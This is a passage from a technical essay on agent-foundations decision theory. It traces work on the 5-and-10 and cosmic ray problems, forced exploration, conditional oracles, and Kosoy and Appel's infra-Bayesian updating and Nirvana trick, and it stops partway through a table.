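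Benson-Tilsen still didn't like the rule, because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and he wasn't sure it would keep the rule if it could edit its code. The rule is also hard to extend to probabilities, because an agent that immediately takes any action it assigns probability zero may only raise that probability to an infinitesimal.

Chris Leong's *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* raises two objections of a different sort. In the first, an agent always pictures the number it is about to choose and never pictures a number at any other time. From scans of its brain, someone might prove that it will picture 5 without proving anything about which bill it will take. They could also prove that if it takes the ten, it will have pictured 10. Supposing that it takes the ten then implies that it pictures both 5 and 10, a contradiction from which any payoff follows.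 This seems not to trigger the chicken rule, which applies only to proofs about the action. The second objection replaces the mental picture with a perfect predictor. If someone can prove from the scans that the predictor will predict the five, then supposing that the agent takes the ten also leads to a contradiction.

These cases are weaker than they look against an agent with an oracle. If the system can prove that the agent won't picture 10, and that taking the ten implies picturing it, then it can prove in one more step that the agent won't take the ten. The rule applies to everything provable, whether or not anyone has written out the proof, so the agent would take the ten and the supposed proof from the brain scan would have been unsound. But if the agent can check only a limited number of proofs, the one about the picture might fall within the limit and the one about the action just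 outside it, and then Leong's contradiction still arises.

Leong objects more broadly that the rule is a hack, because it avoids one contradiction without settling what would happen if the agent acted differently. The objection seems right to me only if the awkward cases matter, and one of them is hard to dismiss.

Suppose the ten pays $10 as usual, but pays nothing if it can be proved that the agent won't take it. An agent that took the ten would get $10, because a sound system never proves that an agent won't do something it does. Yet a modal agent that reasons in Peano arithmetic takes the five. It evaluates the ten by considering the mathematical models (structures that obey the axioms) in which it takes the ten. In each of these models, it takes the ten only because the model contains what counts there as a proof that it won't, so the ten pays nothing.

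### The cosmic ray problem

That agent expects to take the better action only if arithmetic is inconsistent. An agent that reasons with probabilities can similarly expect to take the better action only if its hardware malfunctions.

No real machine is perfectly predictable, so uncertainty about hardware can give every action a positive probability, but this isn't enough to solve the problem. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), a technical report that extends a 2015 conference paper, gives an example. An agent is almost certain to take an inferior action, and will take the best one only if it is hit by cosmic rays, which can flip bits in a computer's memory. Conditional on taking the best action, the agent's decision process has been corrupted, and the agent would pay a significant sum to have it reset. EDT may therefore rank the inferior action higher, because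 taking the best action is evidence of corruption.

Let r be the probability that the agent takes the better action because of a cosmic ray, and d the probability that it takes it on purpose. Then

P(cosmic ray | better action) = r / (r + d)

If r is one in a billion and d is one in a thousand, the result is about one in a million, and the agent can ignore cosmic rays. If d is zero, the result is 1, however small r is. An agent that is sure it would never choose the better action on purpose therefore has reason to fear that action, and it avoids the action, as it expected to.

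Soares and Fallenstein conclude that the real problem is how conditioning works, rather than undefined probabilities. Conditioning on an action brings in whatever could in fact have caused the agent to take it, and these correlations are irrelevant to what would happen if the agent chose the action. Demski and Garrabrant retell the example with an agent that always goes left because it thinks it would have to be insane to go right. They add that uncertainty about the situation doesn't stop spurious proofs either. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the choice between the two bills can still run through the Löb argument for the case where it does.

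Better forecasting doesn't help. A reader of Slepnev's 2010 post had already described a world that gives a utility of 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. The agent's probability module assigns 99% to both "action 1 implies a utility of 1" and "action 2 implies a utility of 5", so the agent takes action 2. Both statements are then true, and a designer who scored the module by how often it assigned high probability to false statements would find nothing wrong.

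Causal decision theory avoids the cosmic ray problem by cutting the links between the action and its causes. The agent imagines an intervention that sets its action and leaves everything else alone, so taking the better action is no longer evidence of radiation. Soares and Fallenstein raise two objections. First, the theory requires a model in which the action is an indivisible event, but a detailed enough description would contain only transistors. A model without the transistors may leave out, for example, that some choices need so much computation that the machine overheats. Second, a causal agent will defect in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, although the two are bound to act alike and would both do better by cooperating. Many philosophers accept that result, but Soares and Fallenstein take it as a reason to look for another theory.

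### Making the agent explore

If an agent has wrong beliefs about an action because it never takes it, one remedy is to force it to take the action occasionally. The best-known version uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about what programs output, and improves them over time. It works like a betting market in which simulated traders buy and sell contracts on statements. The prices serve as probabilities, and traders that bet badly lose money and therefore influence. An agent can look up the market's expected utility conditional on each action and take the action with the highest one.

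Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, shows that such an agent can take the five forever. Suppose one trader starts with most of the wealth and spends it on conditional contracts, which are void if their condition fails. Its contracts on taking the five are accurate, but its contracts on taking the ten make the ten look worse than the five. The agent therefore takes the five, which voids the contracts on the ten, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same in the next round. Garrabrant's first obstacle is that nobody observes the results of actions the agent doesn't take.

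A reader asked whether the market could be forced to give each action at least some minimum probability. Another replied that this wouldn't help because the trader loses money only if the agent actually takes the ten. So in this market, a positive probability helps only if the agent also tries the action.

Under forced exploration, the agent takes an action with some small probability ε, regardless of the action's expected utility. Contracts on the ten then sometimes pay out, the misleading trader goes broke, and the agent learns to take the ten in all but a fraction ε of the rounds. The agent must be unable to predict when it will explore. Otherwise, as Demski and Garrabrant explain, it can treat exploration as a separate case and learn nothing from it about ordinary choices. They suggest a rule much like Nesov's, in which the agent takes a different action whenever it is too sure of what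 it will do.

An agent can learn from trials made by another agent. In a discussion of the method, one commenter described an agent with a brain of size 10^1000 that simulates another with a brain of size 10^999 facing the same two bills. The larger agent can learn from the smaller one's exploration even if the larger agent makes the choice only once.

Garrabrant has two objections to exploration. The obvious one is that an agent that makes many decisions will sooner or later explore something disastrous. If ε is one in a thousand, an agent that makes a million decisions explores about a thousand times. *Musings on Exploration* (2018) lists actions that no agent should try even once, such as launching a nuclear arsenal or overwriting its own code with random bits.

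The objection Garrabrant considers more serious is that exploring an action can be quite different from choosing it. In a prisoner's dilemma with Soares and Fallenstein's payoffs, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. The agent faces an opponent about as powerful as itself that tries to predict and copy its move, and both start by cooperating. When the agent explores by defecting, the opponent can't predict it and cooperates, so the agent gets 3 instead of 2. The agent learns that defecting gives a higher payoff and begins to choose it. The opponent learns to predict this and defects as well, so both end up with 1. The agent never connects this change with its own behaviour, because in each round its random moves have no effect on what the opponent predicted.

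The same thing happens in a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent gets a small reward for taking the ten and a much larger one if a predictor expected it to take the five. Exploration never changes the prediction, so the agent finds that taking the ten always gives slightly more, and it loses the large reward. In a more everyday example from Demski and Garrabrant, an excellent judge of character interviews an applicant for a security guard job. The applicant might gain from stealing as a rare random act, which the interviewer couldn't have foreseen, but wouldn't get the job if stealing were a settled habit.

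In all of these cases the agent's estimates are accurate for exploratory actions, but the agent applies them to deliberate ones. The cosmic ray agent makes a similar mistake when it judges a deliberate action by what happens when radiation causes that action. Exploration can therefore replace one misleading cause of an action with another.

Garrabrant's second obstacle arises because an agent that has learned a mathematical fact would sometimes do better to act as it would have wanted to before learning it. A Bayesian agent can do this by using its earlier probabilities to choose a policy, but nobody knew how to do the equivalent with a logical inductor.

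### Mistakes that never have to happen

*EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* (Taylor, 2018) shows how an agent choosing between the two bills can have the benefit of exploration without exploring. An agent that tries to model every possible world has to model itself modelling the world, and so on without end. Theorists get around this with an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will output, including programs that consult the oracle. Taylor's oracle answers conditional questions, such as whether, given that the agent takes the ten, the chance of a good outcome is above some number. The oracle's answers may be random, but they must be accurate about a world in which programs act on those same answers.

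This leaves too much freedom when a condition has probability zero, because any answer then counts as accurate. An agent could always take the ten and expect a worse result from the five, or always take the five and expect a worse result from the ten. Taylor noticed that the second, bad arrangement breaks down if the agent has any chance at all of taking the ten, because the oracle's answer about the ten must then be correct.

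So Taylor adds a condition based on fully mixed distributions over oracles, which give every possible oracle a positive probability. Under such a distribution, the agent has some chance of taking each bill, so every conditional question has a definite answer. Taylor accepts an arrangement only if it can be built from limits of fully mixed distributions and the accurate answers to them. With two bills, those answers always favour the ten, even in the limit where the chance of a mistake falls to zero, so the agent takes the ten under every acceptable arrangement. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one acceptable arrangement exists.

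Game theorists use a similar idea, trembling-hand equilibrium, to discard strategies that make sense only if no player ever slips. Taylor's agent gets the right answer from imaginary slips, so it avoids the harm that real ones would cause. For choices among three or more actions, Taylor split the agent into a chain of smaller agents that each decide between two options, but this sometimes fails, according to a later correction to the post.

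The method also fails to solve the cosmic ray problem. With the two bills, a ten taken by mistake pays as much as a ten taken on purpose, so even a tiny chance of a mistake gives the right estimate. With cosmic rays, the chance r of a malfunction stays fixed while the chance d of taking the better action by a harmless mistake shrinks towards zero. The probability that radiation is the cause when the agent takes the better action, r / (r + d), therefore approaches 1. In the limit, the agent is again certain that taking the better action means it has been hit by radiation, and avoiding that action satisfies Taylor's condition.

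### Conditionals and counterfactuals

*Musings on Exploration* treats the chicken rule and forced exploration as versions of the same technique. Each preserves some possibility in which the agent takes a given action, so that the agent can condition on taking it. But the agent needs to know what would happen if it took the action, which is a counterfactual, and a conditional probability doesn't necessarily provide that.

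Even when the agent wants a conditional probability, its estimate may be poor. Dividing by a small action probability magnifies any error. This is how two agents whose forecasts differed by only 0.001 could disagree by $10 about the ten-dollar bill. So an agent with limited computing power knows least about the actions it is least likely to take.

*Musings on Exploration* nevertheless gives little weight to Troll Bridge, a problem in which a troll blows up a bridge exactly when the agent crosses it in order to explore. Almost any method of learning by trial has some feature that a troll could punish in this way. The essay instead objects to forced exploration because an agent that never stops exploring will eventually fall into an inescapable trap if the world contains any. An agent that understood this would probably remove the exploration step from its own code.

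The alternative is to explore only when the agent expects the information to be worth the risk. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and gives more weight to simple ones, already does this. But it too is prone to self-fulfilling prophecies. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed that if AIXI initially assigns a high enough probability to any departure from a certain sequence of actions leading to hell, it will follow that sequence forever. *Musings on Exploration* suggests that an agent should ask a human for help when it suspects a trap, at least early on, and that evidence from elsewhere will later expose most false alarms.

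A commenter on the essay doubted that an agent would remove its exploration step. If exploring is useful and the agent can recognize this, the agent has a reason to keep the step. The argument is stronger for the chicken rule, because a sound agent never has to act on the rule and may be unable to reason about alternatives without it.

Demski later questioned whether conditionals and counterfactuals should differ. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he argues that an agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that is sure to lose it money. He concludes that EDT has the right counterfactuals, while conceding that EDT agents do silly things in Troll Bridge. If he is right, the agent in the cosmic ray problem makes no mistake when it conditions on the better action, and a repair has to change the beliefs it held before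 conditioning.

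## How infra-Bayesian agents represent beliefs and update them, 2020 to 2021

Infra-Bayesianism changes both an agent's beliefs before conditioning and the conditioning itself. Kosoy and Appel came to it from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards how to act, and from the question of what such an agent can achieve when all its hypotheses are false. They did not develop it for the cosmic ray problem.

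### When no hypothesis is true

A Bayesian learner starts with a collection of hypotheses, each a probability distribution over everything it might observe, and gives each one a prior probability. If one of the hypotheses is exactly right, the setting is realizable, and the learner's predictions provably converge to the correct ones. If every hypothesis is wrong, the setting is non-realizable, and no such guarantee holds in general.

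Diffractor (Appel's name on LessWrong) and Vanessa argue in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020) that a powerful agent in the real world is always in a non-realizable setting. The agent has to compute with its hypotheses, so each must be easier to compute than the agent is. But the world contains the agent, and perhaps other agents that are more complex still, so no such hypothesis can describe the world exactly.

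In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Kosoy gave a related reason, which is that nobody can reliably tell you what you will do, because you might listen to the prediction and do the opposite. Any forecaster faces this difficulty, because diagonalization can also produce an environment that defies its forecasts. For any program that predicts a sequence of bits, we can define a sequence in which the next bit is always the one the program considers less likely. The program then gives the correct bit a probability of at most one half at every step. A Bayesian program that gave this sequence any prior probability would eventually learn to predict it, so the sequence can't be among the program's hypotheses.

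Kosoy and Appel respond by letting a hypothesis describe only part of the world. Suppose the world is an endless sequence of bits, and one hypothesis is that every even-numbered bit is 0. This hypothesis does not constrain the odd-numbered bits, so it corresponds to a credal set containing every distribution that gives those zeros probability 1, including ones that no computer could calculate.

As with urn II, a Bayesian who averages over the set ends up with a single distribution, which here gives definite probabilities for the odd bits too. She can only use distributions that are easy to compute, so she becomes certain that the odd bits follow some easily computed rule. Kosoy calls this a "dogmatic belief" and is not surprised that it causes trouble, since it is false.

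An infra-Bayesian agent still has a prior, but over sets of probability distributions instead of single distributions. It scores a policy (a plan for what to do after every possible series of observations) by finding the policy's worst case within each set and averaging these worst cases, weighted by the sets' prior probabilities. Kosoy and Appel want a guarantee that if the true environment belongs to one of the sets, and the agent can learn the sets in its prior, then in the long run the agent does at least as well as that set's worst case allows.

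The prior also lets an agent use worst-case reasoning even though, in the worst case, it could be destroyed in the next few seconds whatever it does. A hypothesis under which the agent's actions make no difference has no effect on its choices. Suppose an agent gives probability 0.95 to the hypothesis that a slot machine works normally and 0.05 to the hypothesis that anything could happen. Under the second hypothesis, every action has the same worst case, say 0. An action worth x when the machine works normally therefore scores 0.95x, so the agent ranks its actions exactly as if it were sure the machine worked normally.

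### Why a set of distributions is not enough

Credal sets work well for an agent that chooses its whole policy at the start and then follows it, but they fail when the agent has to update. The natural method is to condition every distribution in the set on what the agent has observed, and this can make the agent abandon a plan it had good reason to adopt.

Diffractor and Vanessa illustrate this with a fair coin. The agent sees how the coin lands, says "heads" or "tails", and gets a reward. It doesn't know which of two environments it is in, and has no probabilities for them. In COPY, the agent gets 1 for saying what the coin shows and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, the agent gets 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever the agent says. If the coin lands heads, the agent gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

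If the coin lands tails, the agent should say "tails", because this helps in COPY and makes no difference in REVERSE HEADS. The best answer after heads is less obvious. The table gives the expected reward of each policy before the toss.

| Policy | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say what the coin shows | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

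The agent therefore plans to say "tails" every time. (A random choice might do better still, but Kosoy and Appel consider only definite policies and treat any coin the agent could toss as part of the environment, where it might be biased or missing.)

If the coin lands heads and the agent conditions each environment on this, saying "heads" is worth 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" is worth 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. Both answers have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan. Conditioning has discarded the good reward that COPY gave in the half of cases where the coin landed tails, which had made REVERSE HEADS the environment to guard against.

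To keep to its plan, the agent has to remember what it would have gained if the coin had landed tails, an expected reward of 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. It also has to keep the probability of heads at one half instead of scaling it up to 1. Saying "heads" is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 in COPY and 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" is worth 0.5 and 0.75. These values match the table, and the agent says "tails" as planned.

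One reader saw no reason why the agent should follow its past self's preferences. The reader changed REVERSE HEADS so that saying "heads" after heads gives a reward of 0.1 instead of 0. Always saying "tails" is still the better plan, with a worst case of 0.5 against 0.3. But once the coin has landed heads, saying "heads" guarantees at least 0.1, while saying "tails" might give 0. Kosoy replied that the same complaint applies to Bayes' rule, which also ties an agent to the prior it started with. Her guarantees describe how well an agent does as judged by its prior, and they may not hold if the agent departs from that prior. This justifies the infra-Bayesian update rule for someone designing a learning agent, but it wouldn't persuade an agent that no longer cares what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way.

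### A-measures and infradistributions

The belief itself includes the two things the agent has to remember. An a-measure is a pair (m, b). The measure m gives weights to outcomes as a probability distribution does, except that the weights need not add up to 1. The number b is at least 0 and records utility already guaranteed. In the coin example, the total weight of m after heads is 0.5 in both environments, and b is 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS.

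Let f be a function that gives the utility of each outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let m(f) be the sum of these utilities multiplied by the weights in m. For a set of a-measures, the expectation of f is the lowest value of m(f) + b:

E(f) = min over (m, b) in the set of [m(f) + b]

(Strictly, it is the greatest lower bound, since an infinite set may have no lowest value.) If every m is a probability distribution and every b is 0, this is the worst-case rule for credal sets.

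An infradistribution is a set of a-measures that is normalized, meaning that a utility of 0 everywhere has expectation 0 and a utility of 1 everywhere has expectation 1. Infradistributions generalize credal sets, which generalize probability distributions, according to the entry *infra-Bayesianism* in nLab, an online mathematics encyclopedia.

Normalizing a set means subtracting E(0) from every b and then dividing both parts of each a-measure by E(1) − E(0). After heads in the coin example, E(0) is 0.25 and E(1) is 0.75, so normalizing subtracts 0.25 and divides by 0.5. This changes the scores for "heads" and "tails" from 0.25 and 0.5 to 0 and 0.5. Normalizing never changes which action scores best. It fails only when E(0) = E(1), which corresponds to division by zero in a Bayesian update. In that case, nothing that happens from then on can affect the agent's worst case.

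### One belief described in two ways

An infradistribution can also be described by its expectation functional, the rule that assigns each utility function f its expectation E(f), instead of by a set. The set determines the functional, and Kosoy and Appel use Legendre-Fenchel duality, a theorem from convex analysis, to show that the functional also determines the set.

The set can be recovered from the agent's expectations alone. For example, when Urn II contains between 40 and 60 red balls out of 100, a bet that pays 1 on red has an expectation of 0.4, so no distribution in the set can give red a probability below 0.4. A bet that pays 1 on black also has an expectation of 0.4, so no distribution can give red a probability above 0.6. This leaves the interval from 0.4 to 0.6, which is the original set. In general, each expectation E(f) rules out every a-measure on which f would be worth less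 than E(f), and the set consists of the a-measures that no f rules out.

Different sets can have the same expectations, because adding an a-measure that is never the worst one doesn't change them. The recovered set is the largest of these sets, and Kosoy and Appel treat it as the standard form of the belief. Their full construction also allows measures with some negative weights, provided that b is large enough to make up for them, but these measures never determine an expectation.

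The expectation functional of a probability distribution is linear, so the expectation of an average of two utility functions is the average of their expectations. For an infradistribution, the expectation of the average can be higher. For example, half a bet on red and half a bet on black is worth 0.5 for certain, although each bet alone has an expectation of 0.4. Such a functional is called concave. Apart from some technical conditions, an infradistribution is any concave functional that is normalized and never falls when utilities rise. Kosoy told AXRP that she finds this description more elegant, and it shortens many proofs from pages to lines.

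### A utility for what did not happen

To update on an event, the agent must say how good things would have been if the event had not happened. Let L be a function that is 1 for outcomes in the event and 0 for all others, and let g give the utility of the outcomes outside it. The raw update, which leaves out the normalization, gives each f a new expectation:

new E(f) = old E(Lf + (1 − L)g)

The agent takes its old expectation of a function that equals f inside the event and g outside it. In terms of a-measures, it keeps the part of m that lies inside the event, multiplies the weights outside the event by the utilities in g, and adds the sum of the results to b. L can also take values between 0 and 1, for evidence that an outcome would produce only some of the time.

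A Bayesian agent can ignore g. With a single distribution, the new expectation is E(Lf) + E((1 − L)g), and the second term is the same for every f, so it can't affect a comparison between actions. With a set of distributions, the second term varies across distributions and can change which one is the worst case. An infra-Bayesian update therefore depends on the agent's utility function and, as Kosoy pointed out on AXRP, on what the agent would have done if the event had not happened.

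Bayesians could also leave out the normalization. Suppose one hypothesis gave an observation five times the probability that another did. A Bayesian records this by raising the prior probability of the first hypothesis relative to the other. She could instead leave the prior alone and keep only the part of each hypothesis that fits the observation, and the remaining weights would preserve the five-to-one ratio. Skipping the normalization also lets the agent update the same belief on several different events and then recombine the results. If it rescaled each result by a different factor, they would no longer combine correctly.

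For an ordinary observation, such as a coin toss, g should be the agent's real utility, which kept the agent to its plan in the coin example. Updating on the agent's own action is different, because once the agent decides on one action, what another would have led to no longer matters to it. This update needs a g that is as neutral as possible, and the simplest candidates are 0 everywhere and 1 everywhere.

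Suppose the set contains two distributions, P and Q. The event has probability 0.2 under P and 0.8 under Q, and the expected utility given the event is 0.9 under P and 0.6 under Q. The table shows the result of the raw update.

| Utility outside the event | Value under P | Value under Q | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0 | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 0.18, from P |
| g = 1 | 0.18 + 0.8 = 0.98 | 0.48 + 0.2 = 0.68 | 0.68, from Q |

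With g = 0 (the 0-update), P determines the result, although it gave the event only a quarter of the probability that Q did. P has little weight left inside the event and nothing to compensate for it, so its expected values are low. Normalizing doesn't help, since dividing by 0.2 turns 0.18 into 0.9, which is P's expectation given the event. An agent that updated this way would be influenced most by the distributions that had given the observed event the lowest probability.

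With g = 1 (the 1-update), the weight outside the event adds 0.8 to P's value but only 0.2 to Q's, so Q determines the result. Subtracting 0.2 from 0.68 and dividing by 0.8 gives 0.6, Q's expectation given the event. In 2020 Kosoy and Appel regarded g = 0 as the closest match to ordinary conditioning, but by 2021 they had concluded that the 1-update was the right one for this purpose.

A distribution that made the event unlikely can still matter if it is gloomy enough. If a distribution gives the event a probability p and an expected utility of u given the event, its value after the 1-update is

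pu + (1 − p) = 1 − p(1 − u)

The worst case is therefore the distribution with the largest p(1 − u), where p is the probability of the event and u is the expected utility. If the expected utility were 0 under P and 0.9 under Q, these products would be 0.2 and 0.08, so P would be the worst case.

The formula also avoids the division by zero that can occur in ordinary conditioning. A distribution that gives the event probability 0 has value 1 after the 1-update, whatever f is. It can't be the worst case unless every other distribution also has value 1, so the agent effectively ignores it.

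### Contradiction as the highest utility

Kosoy and Appel derive the number 1 from what happens when an agent's pieces of information contradict each other, rather than picking it because it gives good results.

An agent combines two pieces of information by taking the intersection of their sets, which keeps only the distributions compatible with both. If it learns that at least 60 of the balls in urn II are red and that at most 40 are, no distribution remains. The worst-case value over an empty set is infinite by convention, since the set contains nothing to lower it.

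When utilities run from 0 to 1, the standard forms of the sets overlap even here. Each contains every a-measure that can be included without lowering an expectation. One of these is the a-measure with no weight on any outcome and a guaranteed utility of 1, because no utility function can have an expectation above 1. It therefore belongs to every set and to every intersection of the sets. On its own, it gives every utility function an expectation of 1. Kosoy and Appel call this the bottom element, since it lies below every other belief when they order beliefs by how much uncertainty they contain. At the top is the set of all distributions, under which a utility function's expectation is its lowest value. The bottom element, which represents a contradiction, is not an infradistribution because it gives even a utility of 0 an expectation of 1.

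Now suppose the agent learns that an event has happened. Outcomes inside the event should stay as they are, and outcomes outside it have turned out to be impossible, so the agent replaces each of them with the bottom element. An outcome x inside the event still has utility f(x), and an outcome outside it now has a value of 1. The agent's expectation is therefore

E(Lf + (1 − L) × 1)

which is the 1-update. The agent gets the same rule whether it sets g to 1 or treats excluded outcomes as contradictions.

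The modal agents described earlier did something similar when they assigned the best outcome to an action because they could prove they wouldn't take it. An agent that looks for the worst case ignores the best possible value, so giving an outcome that value excludes it. In both cases, the high value doesn't mean that the outcome would be good. If an agent judged actions by their best case instead, excluded outcomes would need the lowest possible value. Kosoy agreed with a reader that such an agent would behave the same way in Newcomb's problem. She prefers the worst case because it lets her prove a minimum for how well an agent will do.

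### The Nirvana trick

Kosoy and Appel began assigning the best possible utility to contradictions in 2020, before they had this explanation for it. They wanted their agents to handle predictors, as in Newcomb's problem. But in reinforcement learning, a hypothesis describes how the environment responds to the actions an agent actually takes, so it cannot express a statement such as "the predictor knows which action I will choose".

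To solve this, they wrote down a separate environment for every prediction the predictor might make, without assigning probabilities to which one is real. They added a rule that if the agent ever acts against the prediction built into its environment, it goes to Nirvana, an imaginary state with the highest possible or infinite utility. In Newcomb's problem, this gives the following payoffs.

| Choice | Environment that predicts one box | Environment that predicts both | Worst case |
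|---|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box | £1,000,000 | Nirvana | £1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | Nirvana | £1,000 | £1,000 |

A false prediction is never the worst case, so the agent plans as though the prediction will be correct and takes only the closed box. If the predictor is reliable, the agent never sees a prediction fail, so nothing it observes conflicts with its belief in Nirvana.

The trick worked but looked contrived, and Kosoy told AXRP that she had introduced it as an "ad hoc" idea. It also complicated the mathematics. Kosoy and Appel treated Nirvana as a special kind of observation worth infinite reward, while every other utility stayed between 0 and 1, so they had to write exceptions for it into many of their definitions.

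The 2021 account begins instead with a hypothesis about entire histories, which include the agent's actions along with everything else that happens. To find out what a policy would lead to, the agent does a 1-update on the histories that fit the policy. As long as the agent's actions match a history, the next observation in that history follows. If the agent does something else, it excludes that history and replaces it with the bottom element, which is worth 1. The Nirvana rule therefore follows from the update and doesn't have to be added separately. Kosoy and Appel can still write Nirvana as an actual state if they want the environment to respond to every action in an ordinary way, and the expected utilities stay the same.

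The derivation explains the trick's form but doesn't extend the trick to every problem with a predictor. The agent needs a real chance of proving a false prediction wrong, as Parfit's hitchhiker shows. A traveller is dying in the desert, and a driver will take him to town only if she predicts that he will pay her once they arrive. She is right 99% of the time. The traveller's utility is 0.5 if he survives and keeps his money, 0.4 if he survives and pays, and 0 if he dies. Let N be the utility of Nirvana.

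| Policy | Driver predicts payment | Driver predicts refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396 | 0.01 × N |
| Refuse | 0.99 × N | 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 |

If N is 100, the worst-case score is 0.396 for paying and 0.005 for refusing, so the traveller pays. If N is 1, the scores are 0.01 and 0.005. He still pays, but by a small margin, and the score for paying now reflects the slim chance that the driver makes a mistake instead of the rescue that paying makes likely. In more complicated problems, the same distortion can lead to the wrong choice.

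If the driver never makes a mistake, the method fails for any N. If she wrongly predicts that a traveller will refuse, the traveller dies in the desert and never gets to show that she was wrong, so both policies have a worst case of 0. On AXRP, Kosoy described the same failure in a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where the predictor leaves a box empty because of what the agent would have done on finding it full. She calls problems without this defect pseudocausal, meaning that what happens to the agent can't depend on what it would do in a situation that has probability zero.

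Kosoy suggested that this might be a reasonable limit on which problems a decision theory has to solve. Adding a small amount of random noise also removes the difficulty, since every situation then has some chance of arising. But she considered this fix slightly artificial and wasn't sure it had a deeper justification.

### When excluded outcomes are worth infinity

The hitchhiker example gives a reason to make N as large as possible, and a second version of the theory makes it infinite. In this version, utilities no longer have to lie between 0 and 1, but each utility function must still be bounded. The bottom element is the empty set, and excluded outcomes have infinite utility. The traveller now pays as long as the driver's error rate is above zero, however small it is.

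However, updating becomes much stricter, because the agent discards every a-measure that places any weight outside the event. That weight is now worth infinity, so such an a-measure can never be the worst case. In the example of P and Q, which gave the event probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, the agent discards both, and it would do so even if Q had given the event a probability of 0.999. The set is then empty, so every utility function has an infinite expectation.

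When excluded outcomes are worth infinity and the event is the agent's own choice of policy, any policy that no distribution in the set is certain of gets an infinite score. The agent will choose such a policy however bad its consequences. A prior over several hypotheses doesn't prevent this, because even a hypothesis with a prior probability of one in a million adds infinity to the score. If excluded outcomes are worth 1 instead, that hypothesis can add at most one millionth, so the agent can weigh the reward for defying a prediction against everything else it cares about.

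## The 2021 argument: three ways to write down the cosmic ray problem

In 2021 Kosoy and Appel applied the 1-update to the cosmic ray problem, which they regarded as a strong argument against EDT. Soares and Fallenstein had described the problem without numbers, so Kosoy and Appel added some. An agent chooses between going left, worth 0.4, and going right, worth 0.5. A shower of cosmic rays might flip the agent's decision and send it down the other path. Its decision-making then stays corrupted, so either path is worth 0. There are four possible outcomes: left on purpose (0.4), right on purpose (0.5), left because of a ray (0) and right because of a ray (0).

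Suppose the agent is nearly certain that it will go left. It gives probability 0.999 to left on purpose and the remaining 0.001 to right because of a ray. EDT scores the two paths as follows:

EU(left) = (0.999 × 0.4) / 0.999 = 0.4

EU(right) = (0.001 × 0) / 0.001 = 0

The agent goes left, as it predicted, and never learns that going right on purpose would have been worth 0.5. Its calculation doesn't use that value, because its distribution assigns probability zero to going right on purpose. The agent would still go left if the value were 1.

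The low score for going right also depends on the agent having no reason to go right. Appel, writing as Diffractor, had brought this out with an earlier version of the problem, in which left is worth 0, right is worth −10 and a ray costs a further 1,000. Left really is the better path there, so EDT picks correctly, although it values right at −1,010 and causal decision theory values it at −10. Demski had argued that a bookmaker can profit from such a gap. To do that here, the bookmaker has to get the agent to go right, perhaps with a bet that costs 1 and pays 12 if the agent goes right and no ray strikes. But going right with the bet is worth 1, which is better than 0. The agent now has a good reason to go right, so going right no longer indicates radiation, and the gap disappears. (Demski replied with bets that cost about a millionth of a unit, too little to change the agent's choice.)

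In the 2021 version, right is the better path, so the same kind of estimate costs the agent 0.1.

### One distribution

The simplest way to give this problem to an infra-Bayesian agent is to keep its single distribution and replace ordinary conditioning with the 1-update. The update leaves the weight on the chosen action alone and counts all the other weight as guaranteed utility of 1:

value(left) = 0.999 × 0.4 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.4006

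value(right) = 0.001 × 0 + 0.999 × 1 = 0.999

The agent now goes right because it assigns a low probability to doing so, which is what deterred the EDT agent. Kosoy and Appel imagine the agent being pleased that it gets to "defy destiny".

Going right is the better path, but the agent has chosen it for a bad reason. The high score comes entirely from contradicting the forecast, and the 0.5 is still missing from the calculation. If going right on purpose were worth only 0.3, or 0.01, it would still score 0.999, and the agent would go right and end up worse off.

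The forecast was also wrong, since the agent was almost sure it would go left. Suppose it learns from this and adopts the opposite forecast, with probability 0.999 on right on purpose and 0.001 on left because of a ray. The scores become:

value(left) = 0.001 × 0 + 0.999 × 1 = 0.999

value(right) = 0.999 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.5005

The agent now goes left, so whichever path it confidently expects to take, it takes the other one. This agent fits well with a complaint from a reader who replied to Diffractor about an agent that is very confident of going left and then goes right. The reader blamed the agent's model of the world instead of its decision rule.

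Earlier devices made an agent act against its own forecast only in extreme cases. The chicken rule requires a proof that the agent won't take an action, and the rules for logical inductors apply when an action's probability is close to zero. The 1-update has this effect over a much wider range of probabilities. If the agent assigns probability 0.7 to going left on purpose and 0.3 to going right because of a ray, left scores 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.58 and right scores 0.7, so it still goes right. It stops doing so only when the probability of going right exceeds 0.375. The same effect would be alarming in an agent that is rightly confident it won't launch nuclear weapons, because it could lead the agent to launch them.

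### Going right summons the ray

Kosoy and Appel answer that the agent doesn't have to assign a single probability to its action. An infradistribution can contain many distributions, which can give completely different probabilities for what the agent will do.

One such belief consists of two distributions. In one, the agent certainly goes left on purpose. In the other, it certainly goes right because of a ray. The table shows the value of each path under each distribution after the 1-update.

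| Path | Certain of left on purpose | Certain of right because of a ray | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
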